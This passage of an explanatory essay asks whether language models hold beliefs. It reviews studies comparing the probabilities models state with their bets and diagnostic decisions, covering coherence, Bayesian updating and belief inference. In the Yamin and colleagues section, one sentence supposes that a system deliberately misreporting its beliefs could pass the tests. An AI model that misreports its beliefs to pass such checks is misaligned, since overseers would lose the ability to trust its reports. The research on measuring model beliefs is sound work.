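The set includes every change that resets or shifts a variable without reference to the others, and every random mixture of such changes. An optimal agent's decisions then reveal the causes and probabilities of all the variables that affect its reward, except in rare, finely balanced environments. For a near-optimal agent, the errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to δ. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to choose well after such changes.

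Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. To make good decisions from the first day, without experimenting on patients, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

As with the theorem about goals, the policy could still be a very large table. An observer who has watched the agent respond to all these changes also has few new versions of the environment left to predict. Richens and Everitt expect an observer who has seen fewer changes to recover part of the model, and the observer in the medical example is closer to that position.

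### Language models that bet

A language model is reactive at each step of its output if we count the whole conversation as its current input, although what it writes becomes part of the next input and can serve as memory. Unlike the robot at the fork, it can state a probability as well as act on one, so researchers can compare the probability it states with the one it acts on.

An early study, *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024), found that models often gave probabilities that broke the laws of probability, in ways that resembled people's mistakes. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) then tested how seven models update and act on their probabilities. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three smaller open ones.

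The updating test used 767 medical records. A model received some of a patient's measurements and estimated the probability of diabetes, then received the rest and estimated it again. It also estimated how likely the new measurements would be with and without diabetes. If its first probability was 0.3 and it rated the new measurements twice as likely with diabetes, Bayes' rule requires a new probability of 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.7), or about 0.46. The average squared gap between the models' new probabilities and the ones Bayes' rule required was 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the others, which corresponds to gaps of roughly 24 to 50 percentage points. For every model except GPT-4o, the second probability predicted the diagnosis less well than the first, even though the model had more information.

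Pal and colleagues took these probabilities from the model's relative chances of answering "T" or "F" in a single character. A model that could reason before answering might have updated better.

The betting test used 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had opened after the models' training data ended. Each model gave a probability and, separately, saw a market price and bet part of $100. If a model's probability is 0.554 and the market's is 0.454, the bet that maximises the expected logarithm of its money is (0.554 − 0.454) / (1 − 0.454) of the $100, or about $18.30, on "yes". Each model bet at most 79% of the time on the side its own probability favoured, and the GPT models often bet against their own probabilities in a majority of cases.

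Most of the models could work out which side of a bet to take, since six of the seven always chose the right side when betting on whether a fair coin would land heads. Pal and colleagues also ran the test with two different instructions about what to maximise, and each model bet in the same direction under both about 85% to 90% of the time. An observer could therefore predict a model's bets better from its other bets than from its probabilities.

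The models saw the market price only when betting, and a sensible forecaster might treat it as evidence. But a forecaster who moves their estimate part of the way towards the price should bet less, not switch sides. The betting instructions told the models to form an estimate, so they may have made new ones.

Pal and colleagues also told models that their answers were wrong and checked whether they defended confident answers more often than doubtful ones. A score of 1 means that models always defended more confident answers more often, and −1 means that they always defended them less often. GPT-4o scored 0.84 on average and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.44. For Llama, the score depended on the measure of confidence. On one set of factual questions, Llama scored 0.64 when confidence meant how often it gave the same answer in 100 attempts, but −0.89 when confidence meant the probability that it would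 call its own answer true.

### Could the stated probability be the belief?

A model may assign an illness a 30% probability and still diagnose it because its utilities rank missing the illness as worse than a false alarm. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, therefore looked for tests that work whatever the model's utilities are. They consider agents that tend to choose better options but may do so imperfectly, for example through random variation or a pull towards a default policy. If such an agent really holds the probabilities it states, two things must be true.

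One requirement is that the model's decisions contain no information about the truth beyond its stated probability. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of having a disease, and diagnoses it in 50 of them. If 20 of those 50 have the disease, but only 10 of the others do, the model's decisions reflect something about the patients that the 30% leaves out. The other requirement is that as the stated probability rises, the model's choices shift towards actions that are better if the patient is ill.

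Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. They gave probabilities and decisions in separate conversations, so neither could influence the other.

In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decisions contained information that the stated probabilities lacked, though often not much. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true condition by an average of 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and some of these averages were compatible with no improvement. The average reduction for Llama was 15%. As the stated probability rose, choices moved clearly in the right direction in nine combinations and clearly broke this pattern in only one, Llama on the fever task.

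Yamin and colleagues prove that an outside observer can test only these two requirements without further assumptions about utility. If both hold, some roughly rational agent with the stated beliefs would produce the same data. The model may still not hold those beliefs, and a system that deliberately misreported its beliefs could pass. The proof also assumes that utility depends only on the action and the patient's true condition. If utility could depend on everything in the patient's description, any set of decisions would fit the stated beliefs.

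### One number for sixteen questions

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, don't treat any single answer as the belief. They infer a hidden number z between 0 and 1 from some of a model's answers about a case, and test how well it predicts the rest. They put 16 questions to nine models about 500 cases in each of three areas:

- whether a patient has chronic kidney disease;
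- whether a player in Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, is a werewolf;
- which of two conditions in a social science experiment will produce the higher average result.

Three of the questions ask how likely the event is, and 13 ask for a decision. Twelve of the decisions come in three equivalent forms. For example, a model may have to screen a patient if the probability of disease is at least one third, decide whether to take a bet that wins two points if the patient is ill and loses one otherwise, or decide whether to screen when a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm. An agent that maximises expected value should screen the patient and take the bet whenever the probability of disease is above one third.

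A single number could encode any pattern of answers if the rule for decoding it were complicated enough. Wilder, in *do llms have beliefs*, argues that any attribution needs some standard of what a rational agent would believe and do. Smolin and Wilder use a simple rule for each decision. If P is the chance that the model says yes, then

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α + β × ln(z / (1 − z))

with β greater than 0, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. The model's threshold is the value of z at which P is one half. If the threshold is 0.2 and β is 2, a belief of 0.5 makes "yes" 16 times as likely as "no".

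For the most capable models, beliefs inferred from the probability questions predicted the decisions well, and the decisions predicted the probability answers. When two cases had different answers, the predictions ranked them correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Giving each model two hidden numbers instead of one made no noticeable difference.

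The results on new kinds of question are stronger evidence, because a list of learned responses to medical questions would help little in predicting bets on a game of Werewolf. Smolin and Wilder fitted the rule on two of the three forms of decision, or two of the three areas, and tested it on the third. For the best models, the predictions stayed accurate even when both the form and the area were new.

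Smolin and Wilder don't include a rival device description like the one Orseau and colleagues used. The hidden number might just measure how ill a patient looks on paper, in which case a simple risk score might predict the decisions too. In another experiment, they had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case several times, then generated answers from each piece of reasoning separately. Answers usually predicted one another better when they followed the same reasoning than when they followed different reasoning about the same case. The inferred number therefore partly reflects how the model has assessed the case, as well as the case itself.

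### When words and bets disagree

Smolin and Wilder give the example of a model that states a 60% probability for an event but turns down a bet on it at odds of two to one. Taken at face value, the refusal implies a probability below one third. But if the model regularly accepts such bets once it states 70% or more, an observer who allows for that threshold can still predict its bets from its statements.

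Smolin and Wilder found something like this in weaker models. These models' thresholds often differed from the ones in the instructions and were often higher for bets than for the equivalent decisions. Their answers still depended on a common quantity, but it didn't work as a probability with the same meaning in every question. GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds were much closer to the instructed ones, and the form of the question made little difference in the strongest models.

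When a model's stated probability has no steady relation to the probability its bets imply, as in many of Pal and colleagues' betting tests, we have no good reason to call either one *the* belief. The stated probability may help predict what the model will say, and its bets help predict its other bets. If we chose the bets because actions are better evidence than words, we would overlook that the probability they imply fails to predict the model's own forecasts.

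There are also reasons not to rely on stated probabilities or decisions alone. Training can distort the probabilities a model states without changing what guides its decisions, and Yamin and colleagues found that decisions reveal information beyond those probabilities. But a decision also depends on possible losses, instructions and the model's skill at calculating odds. The choice between the two kinds of evidence matters less in practice for the best models in Smolin and Wilder's study, because one stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

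Prompting can change the result. When Yamin and colleagues told models that they would be scored by squared error, the probabilities from GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 changed about as much as when the same question was repeated. Llama's changed considerably more. Pal and colleagues told models to stick to confident beliefs and be flexible about doubtful ones. This raised Llama's average score for defending its confident answers from 0.59 to 0.75.

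People, like machines, can give different answers depending on how a question is asked. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, Jessica (2026) recounts a talk at which an audience member objected to using the word "beliefs" for language models. The speaker replied that it isn't clear what people's beliefs are either, or that they are consistent. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) found that some models answered fairly consistently, but noted that this is evidence of belief only if one accepts question-answering as the measure.

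Further training can undo this consistency. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) reports that leading models rarely contradict themselves when asked the same question repeatedly. But models fine-tuned on a narrow task, often to study some flaw, frequently contradict themselves, even about AI safety and their own inner workings. A belief that predicts the original model's answers may therefore not predict those of a fine-tuned copy.

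A model can reach different conclusions with the same weights and the same question. In Smolin and Wilder's experiment with repeated reasoning, about half the variation in a model's stated probabilities for a case came from the reasoning it had written before stating them. The different versions still tended to agree, so an observer can say something about what the model believes in general. But the observer can better predict the model's next decision by asking within the same conversation.
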